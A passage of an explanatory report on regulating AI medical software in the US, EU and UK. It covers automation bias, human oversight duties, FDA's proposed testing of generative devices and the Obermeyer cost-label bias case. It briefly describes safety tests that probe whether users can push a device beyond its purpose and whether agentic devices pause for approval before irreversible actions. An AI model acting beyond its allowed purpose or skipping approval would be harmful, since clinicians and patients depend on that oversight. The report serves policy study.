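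The law firm Covington points out that FDA has never defined "time-critical", so it is less clear where urgency begins. The cardiovascular example might suggest a limit of 24 hours. But FDA also treats software as time-critical if it predicts hospital admission for heart failure from readings such as daily heart rate, and it gives no time limit for that prediction.

FDA cites automation bias to justify its concern with urgent decisions. It distinguishes errors of commission, where someone follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where someone fails to act because the software did not prompt them. FDA thinks both are more likely when there is no time to consider other information. *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice*, by the law firm Cooley, objects that physicians make urgent decisions all the time and that FDA's only source on automation bias is a 2004 aeronautics paper.

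The complaint about the source is fair, but newer evidence gives Cooley's side little support. In Qazi and colleagues' first trial, flawed advice misled physicians even though they had an average of 12.5 minutes per case. This suggests that FDA is right to worry about over-reliance but too optimistic about how much time alone can reduce it.

### What changed in 2026

FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026, without a formal comment period, and reissued the new version with a minor correction on 29 January. FDA commissioner Marty Makary presented the revision as a way to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation", but Covington sees no fundamental shift.

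The biggest change concerns software that gives a single recommendation. In 2022, FDA held that such software failed the criterion on recommendations and needed to offer a list of options. Covington notes that this seemed to require a list even when only one option made sense. That objection was a good one, because adding inferior treatments to a list does not make the advice safer.

FDA has kept its interpretation of the law but now exercises enforcement discretion. It does not intend to enforce the device rules when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. For example, software may recommend a specific antibiotic based on the patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. This gives developers less security than the exception itself, because FDA could change the policy without a new law.

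FDA does not explain how a developer should establish that only one option is appropriate. For some infections, a guideline may establish this. For the woman with atrial fibrillation, the answer depends partly on how she weighs a bleed against a stroke. Most patients in Rusin and colleagues' study feared a stroke more, so a developer might conclude that the anticoagulant is the only appropriate choice. But forgoing the drug could also be appropriate for a patient who fears bleeding more, and a tool that shows only one option makes this easier to overlook.

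The other changes are smaller. FDA moved its objection to urgent uses from the criterion on recommendations to the one on independent review. According to the National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026), the January text still had some of the old wording in at least one place, possibly by oversight. The later correction removed some references to time-critical decisions. FDA also loosened its recommendations on what developers should disclose about an algorithm. In 2022 it recommended describing the algorithm's logic or methods, but it now recommends describing the general approach and offers the logic or methods as one way to do so.

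### Intended to help, or shown to help?

To meet the criterion on independent review, a developer must intend the software to let clinicians review the basis for its recommendations independently, but doesn't need evidence that they succeed. FDA says only that developers may need to test usability "in some cases". Such a test could show that doctors find and understand the list of studies, which is easier than noticing that the recommendation is wrong.

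Suppose a tool makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. If clinicians catch 90% of the errors, five get past them, compared with 35 if they catch only 30%. The tool could qualify for the exception in either case with the same information on the screen, because the four criteria don't set a minimum catch rate. Developers must also judge for themselves whether their software qualifies, so a tool that depends on clinicians' vigilance can reach hospitals before anyone has measured how many errors they catch.

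The Secretary of Health and Human Services can bring software back under the device rules, after notice and a period for comment, if the software is reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences. This power helps only if the government learns of the danger, and it may not, because a software error that a doctor has accepted can look like an ordinary misdiagnosis.

The American rule still has much in its favor. Much of the software it covers does work that doctors could do with a reference book, such as matching a patient to a guideline or warning that two drugs interact. Requiring device approval seems unnecessary for a search that a pharmacist can repeat in a minute. The exception also encourages disclosure, since developers who show the sources and reasoning can avoid a costly approval process. And clinicians can catch mistakes that the FDA cannot, such as a recommendation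 that overlooks a patient's allergy or recent bleed.

Heavier regulation can also harm patients if it leads developers to build tools that withhold useful recommendations for legal reasons. The National Law Review reports a concern, shared by the former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb, that developers would deliberately limit what their products could do to avoid the uncertainty of the 2022 rules.

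These arguments are most convincing when checking is quick. FDA suggests that a drug interaction alert should link directly to a trusted source, such as the current drug label, which a doctor can open during an appointment. The arguments are weaker for software that combines dozens of studies, and weaker still for a language model whose answer may contain 20 cited claims. FDA's guidance mentions AI only in passing, as one method a developer might describe. The agency is consulting separately on generative AI (Mondaq, *FDA Seeks Input For Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*, 2026). Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that groups representing healthcare providers want technology companies to be responsible for such devices, saying the makers are best equipped to evaluate them.

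For tools that are slow to check, the exception could reasonably depend on a small trial with planted errors. The second trial by Qazi and colleagues involved 72 physicians and six cases, and most companies could run one of that size. Requiring such a trial for every drug interaction alert would be excessive.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. An AI medical device counts as high-risk if device law requires an independent organisation, called a notified body, to assess it before sale. The law firm Taylor Wessing says this covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, including clinical decision support software. Some low-risk devices that manufacturers can certify themselves may not count as high-risk.

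Article 14 requires developers, whom the Act calls providers, to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. According to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people in charge of oversight must be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for unexpected behaviour;
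- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or override its output;
- interrupt it safely.

Like the American criterion, these duties concern what people are able to do. The word "effectively" may leave a European regulator more room to ask for results. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) discusses methods that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. For the CT system, a checklist might cover whether radiologists can dismiss a flag, and the system could pass even if every radiologist accepted every flag. In an experiment, researchers would add wrong flags and count how many the radiologists dismiss.

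Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They criticise it for requiring the developer only to enable people to be aware of automation bias, not to reduce the bias. The trial in Pakistan supports their doubt that awareness is enough, since the planted errors misled even physicians with AI training.

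Laux and Ruschemeier also argue that the duty falls on the wrong party, or at least on too few parties, because the bias has organisational causes as well as technical ones. A developer can design a clear screen, but the hospital decides how long a radiologist has for each scan. Their third objection is that the duty is hard to enforce, because showing that someone over-relied on a system requires knowing what the right decision would have been. This is a serious problem for treatment decisions that depend on a patient's values, but less so for diagnosis, where a biopsy or a later scan often reveals the answer. They propose that the technical standards for the Act should refer to current research on the bias, which would at least make it harder to treat a warning in the manual as sufficient.

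According to the European Commission's *Article 26*, hospitals and other deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them the support they need. Deployers must also monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents.

The Act does not define the necessary competence, and one person may not have all of it. A radiologist can judge a flagged scan, but discovering that the system has become less accurate since last year takes someone who has access to the results and knows statistics. That person also needs the system's automatic logs, which deployers must keep for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose requires it. Checking a tool that predicts strokes over a year would need at least a year's logs.

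Lawmakers were stricter about one other use of AI, remote biometric identification, which includes recognising faces in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control. This resembles Kempt and Nagel's proposal for a second physician, except that it applies even when the first person agrees with the system. Article 14 has no such requirement for medical AI.

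### When the European duties begin

Neither article yet binds a hospital that uses an AI medical device. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a set of amendments that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems. The duties now apply to medical devices from 2 August 2028, a year later than planned. They apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed separately in Annex III of the Act, such as those in education. The European Union attributed the postponement to delays in preparing technical standards and setting up national authorities.

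The amendments also weakened a general duty to train staff. Developers and deployers previously had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". Now they must help staff develop it, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level. Article 26 still requires competent overseers, but a doctor who uses a system without being its designated overseer is less assured of proper training.

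The medical device industry wanted a larger change. MedTech Europe (2026), a trade association, had argued for putting the AI requirements into device law so that companies would have only one set of rules to follow. The European Parliament similarly proposed moving medical devices from Section A of the Act's Annex I to Section B. The final law moved machinery to Section B but left medical devices in Section A, so the AI Act will apply to medical devices directly, alongside device law.

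Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, says the decision did not change what developers must achieve, because device law would otherwise have taken over the same requirements. But it could have made a considerable difference to hospitals. Only a few articles of the AI Act apply to products in Section B, and Article 26, which requires hospitals to choose competent overseers, is not one of them. Hospitals would have lost that duty unless device law had gained an equivalent rule.

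By 2 August 2027, the European Commission has to specify where medical device law already protects people at least as well as the AI Act, and developers may then be exempt from the overlapping requirements. The Commission can do this for Article 14 but not for Article 26. Taylor Wessing also describes a Commission proposal from December 2025 that would make device law the main framework and limit the AI Act's role. If legislators adopt it, the oversight duties could change again before they take effect.

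Many older systems will stay outside the rules even after August 2028. If a developer first sells a CT system in June 2028 and does not significantly change its design, a hospital can buy another copy in 2029 without either article applying to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, and this deadline may apply to systems used in some public hospitals.

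## What do regulators check themselves?

A regulator reviews AI software before sale if the software counts as a medical device and carries enough risk. The review starts with the intended use, the developer's statement of what the software does, which patients it is for and who will use it. That statement determines what the tests have to show. A system that moves suspicious CT scans to the top of a radiologist's list needs different evidence from one that reports on the same scans without a radiologist, even if both use the same neural network.

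In the United States, FDA sorts medical devices into three classes by risk. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a briefing for Congress, AI devices have mostly fallen into the middle class and reached the market through the 510(k) procedure. The developer has to show that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, and FDA compares the two devices' intended uses, technology and performance test results. A developer with a novel device of low or moderate risk can request a "de novo" classification instead. Devices in the highest class need premarket approval, which requires clinical evidence from the developer.

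Comparing a new system with an older one is quick and often reasonable, but it can carry over gaps in the older system's evidence. Suppose an older CT system finds 95% of the abnormalities in a set of stored scans (an invented figure). A new system that also finds 95%, with no more false alarms, looks equivalent. If nobody studied whether patients did better when radiologists used the older system, the new one can match it without anyone studying that either.

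The FDA's list of authorised AI devices goes back to 1995 and now has about 1,450 entries, mostly in radiology, cardiology and neurology. Most of these devices came through the 510(k) pathway, where developers can often rely on stored data. The total therefore doesn't show how many were tested prospectively on patients, and a hospital has to look up the evidence for each device.

In the European Union, the manufacturer chooses and pays a notified body, which does most of the checking. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines technical documents, which must include an evaluation of clinical data on the device or, in some cases, on an equivalent one. For medium-risk devices, it examines the full documents for only a sample of the manufacturer's products. American and European reviewers both depend largely on tests that the developer ran or commissioned.

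In Harvard Gazette's *AI is speeding into healthcare. Who should regulate it?*, I. Glenn Cohen of Harvard Law School says that no federal regulator ever reviews the vast majority of medical AI, and probably no state regulator does either. He gives no figure, and one can't be calculated from FDA's list, which covers only what the agency has authorised. Some of the unreviewed AI is exempt because clinicians are supposed to check it, and some only helps with tasks like purchasing. Cohen sees a clearer need to regulate the chatbots that people use for their mental health, which not even a hospital has reviewed. But he doesn't propose that FDA review everything, which in many cases would be prohibitively expensive.

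### FDA's paper on generative AI

FDA has very little experience of authorising generative AI, which produces new content such as text or images. In June 2026, the Congressional Research Service wrote that FDA did not appear to have authorised any generative device. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), by Innolitics, a consultancy that takes companies through FDA review, counts one, UpDoc, which FDA cleared in December 2025. It says UpDoc holds a conversation with the user but follows a fixed protocol, so the two sources may define "generative device" differently. FDA has also given "breakthrough" status to at least two products that draft reports on chest X-rays, but Mondaq's *FDA Seeks Input On How To Regulate Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* notes that this status is not permission to sell them.

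On 18 August 2026, FDA published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, a discussion paper with 26 questions for the public. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance. On the paper's web page, FDA says it is not proposing a policy change, and it leaves open whether it would need new legal powers to do what the paper describes.

Reviewers normally judge software on a representative sample of its inputs and outputs. This works better for a risk score than for a chatbot. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes the FDA as acknowledging that the range of inputs and outputs of generative AI devices may be too large for such testing to be practical.

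### Two axes of risk

FDA suggests rating each function of a device on two scales. One is how independently the function acts. At the bottom are functions that give information without directing anyone, such as a cardiovascular risk score. Above them are functions that direct the user towards an action, then functions that act under a clinician's supervision, and finally functions that act alone. The other scale is how severe the consequences could be if someone relied on a wrong output. Innolitics gives these examples from the paper:

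| | Milder consequences | More severe consequences |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Advises | Hydrocortisone for poison ivy | Whether to go to hospital with chest pain |
| Acts alone | Prescribes antibiotics for confirmed strep throat | Starts an order for clot-dissolving drugs after a stroke |

The FDA would rate a function by its substance rather than its label, so adding "talk to your doctor" to firm advice would not make it count as only information. It would also assess whole conversations, since a chatbot can begin with general facts and end by telling someone to change their insulin dose. It would count advice that is too cautious as an error, as well as advice that is not cautious enough, because a tool that sends everyone to hospital also does harm.

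The difficult cases are outputs that the user cannot check. WSGR, a law firm, gives the example of software that processes a signal and reports a measurement. The software doesn't tell the user what to do, but a user who can't tell whether the measurement is right may act on a wrong one. Mondaq reports that the FDA is considering ranking such functions as more consequential.

That seems to be the wrong scale. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares FDA's scheme to the international standard for managing device risks, which separates how likely a harm is from how severe it is. When clinicians check poorly, more errors get past them, but each error does the same damage as before. Checkability therefore affects how likely harm is, which FDA's scale of independence matches more closely. Developers need to know whether making an output easier to check would lower a device's rating,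 and on which scale.

Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that FDA's paper does not explain which functions count as devices, how much evidence each part of the grid would require, or how the grid relates to the three existing device classes.

### Testing a device like a doctor

The FDA proposes to address the problem of endless inputs with a "competency-based" assessment, modelled loosely on how clinicians earn their credentials. Examiners test a sample of a medical student's knowledge and reasoning, supervisors watch the student at work, and the licensing body infers that the student can handle cases they weren't tested on.

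For a device, the counterpart of the exam would be benchmarking, or running standard tests without patients. The tests would cover safety, clinical proficiency and generalizability, meaning whether the device performs equally well across different patients and conditions. A safety test might check how quickly the device tells someone with worsening symptoms to seek help, or whether a user can get it to give advice outside its purpose. Refusing too much would also count as a failure. A proficiency test might ask for a drug dose adjusted for weight and kidney function. A generalizability test might repeat a question in different words, or compare results across dialects. Devices that plan and carry out tasks by themselves would face additional tests, such as whether they stop for human approval before doing something irreversible.

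FDA would test the finished product, with its instructions, safeguards and screens, and not just the underlying model. It would then want clinical confirmation, which could take any of five forms:

- running the device on the records of past patients;
- "shadow deployment", where the device runs during real care but its outputs stay hidden from those giving it;
- conversations with actors trained to play patients;
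- having clinicians judge its outputs on real cases;
- a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

Not every device would need a prospective study. FDA also asks what to compare a device with when a question has no single correct answer. Options include a panel of qualified clinicians, a typical clinician, or the care a patient would get without the device, which might be none. For some devices, it may be right to test the clinician and the device together. The trials with planted errors are a good reason to do this, because a device's own score doesn't measure how often it misleads the person using it.

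Lenz thinks benchmarking and confirmation are mostly new names for steps that device makers already know as verification and validation. She also points out that developers are supposed to derive their pass marks from a specification of what the device must do, but that FDA does not discuss how to write one for a device whose answers vary.

### How far does the comparison with doctors go?

Suppose a chatbot holds 300 test conversations and gives no dangerous advice. At the usual 95% confidence level, its true rate of dangerous advice could still be as high as about 1%. At that rate, about 1,000 out of 100,000 users could get dangerous advice.

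The same arithmetic applies to a student who answers 300 questions without a dangerous mistake, but examiners can also draw on what they know about how people learn. A student who can adjust a dose for failing kidneys has nearly always understood something about kidneys, and will still understand it when the question is reworded. That inference is weaker for a language model, since rewording alone can change its answer. A model may also have seen the test questions in training. Innolitics reports that FDA lists this problem, called contamination, among the weaknesses of public benchmarks. Digital Health Insights' *FDA floats “board exam” model for regulating GenAI medical devices* (2026) recalls that headlines predicted the end of human clinicians when an early version of ChatGPT achieved a passing score on the American medical licensing exam in 2023. The same score would have meant much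 more from a student, because the exam is only one of the requirements a student has to meet.

The other parts are harder to copy. Before doctors practise alone, they spend years under supervisors who see how they behave when they are unsure or a patient disagrees with them. Doctors can also lose their licence, which gives them a reason to call for help in time. And a model's blind spot affects patients in every hospital that uses it, not just the patients of one doctor.

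In some ways, though, a model is easier to examine than a person. Developers can ask a chatbot the same question 100 times in different words and repeat the whole exam every night, which nobody can do with a student. An independent organisation could also keep the questions private so that no model trains on them. A good benchmark can therefore show more about a model's knowledge and consistency than a licensing exam shows about a doctor's. It is weaker evidence about how the model handles unusual situations that nobody thought to include, and supervised practice helps most with those.

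### After the device is on sale

The FDA is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" about some devices if developers monitor them more closely once they are on the market, according to Axios' *FDA considers assessing AI devices like doctors* (2026). WSGR lists three kinds of monitoring in the paper. Developers could repeat the benchmarks on a schedule and after any change, independent clinicians could review samples of real conversations, and someone could watch for drift, a decline in performance as the patients, data or model change.

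Innolitics has argued for this trade since 2024. It reasons that a study before sale tests one version on one group of patients, while monitoring catches failures that nobody could predict. Innolitics is right about drift, but it sells help with getting such devices to market and so has an interest in a lighter review. Patients who use the device before anyone notices a problem can be harmed. Suppose one answer in 1,000 is dangerous, the device gives 50,000 answers a month, and clinicians review 500 of them. There is a 61% chance that a month's review includes none of the 50 or so dangerous answers. They would have to review about 3,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing even one, and they would still have to recognise it as dangerous.

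Lenz doubts that FDA will make the trade. The agency has said that data collected after sale could fill gaps in the evidence, but in her experience it has been reluctant to act on this. Industry support for more monitoring is also mixed. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, has told FDA that prescriptive new monitoring rules for AI devices could harm safety and innovation, according to MedTech Dive.

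FDA reviews a device on the assumption that it will stay largely the same, and a significant change can require a new submission. Since 2022, the law has let developers describe the changes they plan to make, and how they will test them, in a "predetermined change control plan". For example, a developer could plan to retrain its CT system every six months and release the new version only if it still finds 95% of abnormalities on a fixed set of scans.

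This works less well when another company makes the change. Many generative devices will run on a foundation model, a general-purpose model that the device maker licenses from a large AI developer. The developer then decides when to update the model. FDA asks how device makers could detect and respond to such updates, and Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible means. FDA also raises the idea of a voluntary file in which the developer would give the agency confidential information about the model. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) notes that submitting this file would not authorise the model for any medical use, and the device maker would still have to show that its own product was safe and effective.

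### Disagreements over the framework

The comment period ended on 19 October 2026. FDA received more than 500 comments with widely differing advice, according to *GenAI* from RAPS, a professional society for regulatory specialists. Respondents included patients, healthcare providers and medtech firms (Reuter, 2026, *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?*).

In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business federation whose members include device makers and model developers, supports the two scales but wants clear criteria and worked examples. It expects that without them, two manufacturers would rate similar devices differently. It also fears that if a slightly higher rating brings a much heavier regulatory burden, companies will design their products to stay just below the threshold. That fear is reasonable,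 since the American exception for decision support already gives developers a reason to leave out useful data.

The Chamber objects to the word "competency" because it suggests that a system has general, human-like ability. It prefers tests of specific tasks, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to refer them. This is closer to FDA's plan than it sounds, because FDA would also choose its tests according to the intended use. But the word "competency" could mislead a patient who hears that a chatbot has passed an assessment like a doctor's.

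The disagreement is sharper over functions for patients. FDA is considering whether to rate these as riskier, since patients may not notice a wrong output. The Chamber replies that the risk depends on what happens between the output and the action, including whether a qualified person reviews the output. The Chamber is right that these tools differ in risk, since one that prepares questions for next month's appointment is much safer than one that tells a patient to change a dose tonight. However, the trials with planted errors suggest that FDA should not rate a tool as much safer because someone reviews its output until the share of errors such reviewers catch has been measured.

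Specialists also disagree about how much of this FDA could do under existing law. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the necessary changes are "dramatic" and Congress would almost certainly have to act. Lenz thinks the proposals for review before sale fit within existing processes, and that only the monitoring might need new powers. FDA says it wants to issue formal guidance eventually, but this could take years. It published its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019, and the key guidance documents followed several years later.

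### The British commission

In the United Kingdom, a commission has advised the government on many of the same problems. The MHRA, the agency that regulates medicines and devices, published the commission's report, *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026), on 10 September. The report makes 44 recommendations for a new framework, and their main theme is a shift from a single check before sale to checks throughout a product's life.

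Eastern Eye's *Can rules built for stethoscopes and plasters keep up* quotes Lawrence Tallon, the agency's chief executive, as saying this is necessary because AI products "learn, they adapt, they drift". This is a little too general, since many medical AI systems do not learn from the patients they see. But even a fixed model can get worse if the hospital buys a new scanner or starts treating different patients.

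The commission recommends change control plans like the American ones. It also wants regulators to be able to withdraw approval from products that stop working well and penalise developers who fall short. It would allow staged authorisation, in which clinicians use a new system under close supervision before it becomes widely available. Eastern Eye compares this to the "L plate" on a learner driver's car. The trade association techUK, which welcomed the report, writes in *Safe, Fast and Trusted* that low-risk tools would get lighter oversight and that regulators would concentrate on the medical functions of products that do several things.

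Staged authorisation resembles a doctor's training more than a benchmark does, but it depends on supervisors who notice errors. The FDA's shadow deployment avoids this problem because nobody acts on the outputs, but that also means it can't show how the system affects clinicians' decisions. A regulator could require shadow deployment first and staged authorisation second, to find the worst errors before any patient was exposed to them.

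Monitoring also depends on people reporting problems. Britain's Yellow Card scheme already collects such reports, but many clinicians do not know that it covers AI devices, according to Mondaq's *AI In Healthcare*, which summarises the 761 responses to the commission's call for evidence. The commission wants clearer routes for reporting, and contracts that set out what manufacturers and healthcare providers are each responsible for.

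The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October 2026, as Gowling WLG's *AI In Healthcare* (2026) reports, and the MHRA invited developers to apply for the next phase of AI Airlock, a programme in which it supervises the testing of AI devices. The government's response does not immediately change the law, according to Burges Salmon's *UK Regulation Of AI In Healthcare Will Move To Lifecycle Monitoring* (2026), so for now the British plan is firmer than the American one mainly in what the government intends to do.

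### The single patient

Even a good file describes only groups of patients. A regulator can confirm that a CT system finds 95% of abnormalities, but not whether a particular patient is among the 5% it misses. If the stroke tool overlooks a bleed that the woman with atrial fibrillation had last month, the regulator will learn of the error only if someone notices and reports it. The FDA often says that it does not regulate the practice of medicine. Cohen thinks that boundary is hard to draw for AI, because the same system can perform very differently depending on a hospital's staff, training and resources.

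A regulator is even less able to check a patient's values. On the invented figures for the anticoagulant, the median patient in the Polish study would want the drug at any yearly stroke risk above about 0.7 in 100. A patient who thinks a bleed is as bad as a stroke would want it only above about 2.7 in 100. If a regulator approves a tool that recommends the drug above 2 in 100, it accepts a compromise that is wrong for the first patient at risks between about 0.7 and 2 in 100, and for the second between 2 and about 2.7.

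A panel of clinicians would weigh strokes against bleeds in its own way, so comparing the tool with a panel would not solve this. The regulator could require the developer to show the expected numbers of strokes and bleeds with and without the drug, instead of only a recommendation. The doctor could then discuss these numbers with the woman, but would still have to ask her how much she fears each outcome.

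## What can only developers check, and what must they disclose?

Much of what a regulator knows about an AI system comes from the developer, and a hospital usually knows less than the regulator. To begin with, only the developer can see:

- which patients' records it used for training, and which it left out;
- where the labels came from, meaning the answers that the system learned to reproduce (a scan labelled "abnormal" might reflect a biopsy or one radiologist's opinion);
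- which tests the system failed, including tests of earlier versions;
- what changed from one version to the next.

A developer can mislead hospitals by leaving out poor results, even if everything it publishes is true. Suppose a CT system finds 85% of abnormalities, and the developer tests it at ten hospitals on 100 abnormal scans each (these figures are invented). The results will vary by chance, and the best of the ten will be about 90% on average. If the developer publishes only that result, a hospital will expect the system to miss about 10% of abnormalities, when it actually misses 15%.

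Developers who build a generative device on another company's foundation model often know little about the model's training data or design, and the supplier can update it. This makes it hard to tell where an error came from, according to Mondaq's *A US Discussion Paper On How To Regulate Generative AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The paper also lists prompts, guardrails and the way the device retrieves information as parts that can change.

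Suppose a tool that summarises patients' records starts leaving out allergies. The device maker can restore its own earlier prompts and see whether the problem goes away. If it doesn't, the supplier's model is a likely cause, but the device maker may be unable to find out what the supplier changed. Running the same tests every night would at least narrow down when the summaries got worse.

### The cost of care as a measure of need

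Developers also decide what a system should predict. This choice is partly a value judgement, though it can look purely technical. The best-known example in medicine comes from *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, *Science*, 2019).

Researchers studied a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to choose patients for a programme that offered extra care, including more attention from nurses and easier access to appointments. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically. Doctors were prompted to consider the programme for patients who scored lower but above a second cut-off.

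The researchers had scores and medical records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large academic hospital. They compared how many chronic illnesses Black and White patients with the same score had. If the score measured need equally well for both groups, the counts should have been about the same. But at the automatic cut-off, Black patients had 4.8 chronic illnesses on average and White patients had 3.8, so Black patients had to be sicker to get the same help.

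The developer had not used race as an input, but the choice of label caused the problem. The algorithm predicted how much a patient's care would cost, and the health systems treated this as a measure of how much care the patient needed. Sicker people usually cost more, but among patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including distrust of the health system and barriers to care such as transport and time off work.

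Suppose two patients each have five chronic illnesses. One sees several specialists and costs $12,000 a year. The other can't easily take time off work, so misses appointments and costs $9,000. A perfect cost model would predict those amounts. If the programme accepts everyone with predicted costs above $10,000, only the first patient gets in, and a test of the model against next year's bills would find no error.

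Obermeyer and colleagues ran a simulation to estimate how much this mattered. They replaced healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the share of Black patients among those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

That figure describes an ideal correction, which a real model might not achieve. The researchers also trained new models with different labels. Black patients made up about 14% of the top-scoring group when the model predicted total cost, and about 27% when it predicted the number of active chronic illnesses. Changing the label had a smaller effect than the ideal correction, but it nearly doubled Black patients' share without adding race as an input.

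### Why no doctor could have noticed

A doctor saw one patient and one score at a time. Even a doctor who suspected a problem would have had too few patients to confirm it. Suppose a practice has 2,000 patients, of whom 60 are in the top 3% of scores. If 17.7% of those 60 are Black, the doctor has about 11 Black patients to compare with the rest. The number of chronic illnesses varies a lot between patients. With a standard deviation of 2.5 (an invented figure), the doctor would need about 100 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of one illness.

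Doctors could recommend patients who had not qualified automatically, but Obermeyer and colleagues found that doctors' decisions made up for only a small part of the bias, much less than a different label would have.

Outside researchers found the problem, so developers aren't strictly the only ones who can find such faults. But the researchers needed the scores, the records and knowledge of what the algorithm predicted, and outsiders seldom get all of these. They contacted the developer, which repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same bias. Together they tried training the algorithm to predict a combination of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients, compared with white patients with the same score, by 84%. The developer could apparently have run this check without waiting for the researchers.

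The case is relevant to a federal rule on discrimination in health programmes. The American Medical Association (AMA) reports that the final rule requires physicians to make "reasonable efforts" to identify and reduce discriminatory harm from algorithms. The AMA had opposed that part of the proposal. Its objection has some force, since a doctor could have carefully examined every score in the practice and still missed the bias. A more realistic duty would be to ask whether the developer or the hospital had compared equally sick patients from different groups.

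Such a comparison depends on what the programme is for. If a health system wants to save money, predicting cost is defensible, although predicting the cost of avoidable hospital stays would be better. If it wants to help the sickest people, it should predict illness, but a count of chronic illnesses gives mild asthma the same weight as heart failure.

### How often should an alarm go off?

An alert threshold contains a value judgement too, like the stroke tool's cut-off. Imagine a sepsis alarm for hospital wards, tested on 1,000 patients of whom 50 develop sepsis. The developer can set it to go off at a high, medium or low predicted risk, with these invented results:

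| Threshold | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| Medium | 40 | 10 | 220 |
| Low | 45 | 5 | 400 |

Moving from the high threshold to the medium one catches 10 more cases and adds 120 false alarms, or 12 per extra case. Moving from medium to low catches 5 more cases and adds 180 false alarms, or 36 per extra case. The medium threshold is therefore the best of the three only if catching one more case is worth between 12 and 36 false alarms. A developer who chooses it has accepted, perhaps without noticing, a value in that range.

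The right weight may differ between hospitals. If a nurse needs ten minutes to check each false alarm, false alarms take about 67 hours of nurses' time at the low threshold and about 37 at the medium one. A well-staffed ward might accept the extra 30 hours. On an understaffed ward, nurses might start to ignore the alarm, so the low threshold could catch fewer cases than the table shows.

The developer can best produce this table, but the hospital knows how many nurses are on duty at night. It would help if the developer published the whole table and let the hospital adjust the threshold. The statement that the alarm "detects 80% of cases" is accurate for the medium setting, but it leaves out that someone chose that setting.

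### American disclosure rules

In principles adopted in 2023, the AMA called for laws requiring disclosure of key information about how developers design AI systems, where possible. This would include potential sources of inequity in "problem formulation", which covers decisions like using cost as a measure of need.

The nearest American requirement applies to electronic health record software certified under a programme run by the federal health IT office (ASTP/ONC). Since the start of 2025, this software has had to give users access to 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools that its developer supplies. They cover what the tool predicts, how people should and should not use it, which patients the training data included, how the developer assessed fairness, and how the tool performed in outside tests.

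The rule has a large gap. The record developer does not have to supply a tool's attributes if the hospital buys the tool from another company and connects it to the record system on its own.

In December 2025, the same office proposed removing the requirement as part of a broader cut to its certification rules. One argument for removal is that writing and updating 31 entries costs money, and few doctors will read them during an appointment. But the entries are most likely to help the people who choose tools for a hospital. If they had seen that a tool predicted "total cost next year", they could have asked why a programme for sick patients was using it. The entry would not have revealed the difference of one chronic illness, which somebody had to measure.

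Congress could also change which office oversees a tool. According to ExecutiveGov's *Senate Draft Bill Seeks Inputs on Healthcare AI Oversight* (2026), Senator Bill Cassidy has released a draft bill that would specify which AI products FDA oversees and which the health IT office does. It is meant to ensure that riskier tools are examined rigorously while making lower-risk ones easier to get. But a tool's apparent risk is a poor guide to the value judgements in it. A score that ranks patients for extra appointments seems low-risk compared with one that recommends chemotherapy, yet the score in the Obermeyer case disadvantaged many people.

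### What European hospitals will be told

Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to give deployers enough information to interpret the output and use it appropriately. For AI medical devices, this duty starts on 2 August 2028, along with the oversight duties. The instructions for use must cover the system's purpose, its accuracy, known risks, changes the developer has planned and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they must also cover how well the system performs for particular groups and give relevant information about the training and test data.

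A hospital might learn from this that a CT system is less accurate on older scanners, or that the developer tested it on very few people over 80. But the words "where appropriate" leave developers some room to decide how much detail to give, and Article 13 does not explicitly require them to explain the value judgements behind a design.

Annex IV of the Act does require developers to record some of these judgements in a technical file, which covers the main design choices, the assumptions behind them and what the system is designed to optimise. The file is for notified bodies and public authorities, so a notified body could read why a developer chose cost as the label, while the hospital got only a description of the score. Giving hospitals a short version of that part of the file would take little extra work, because the developer has already written it.

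### Disclosure after a patient is harmed

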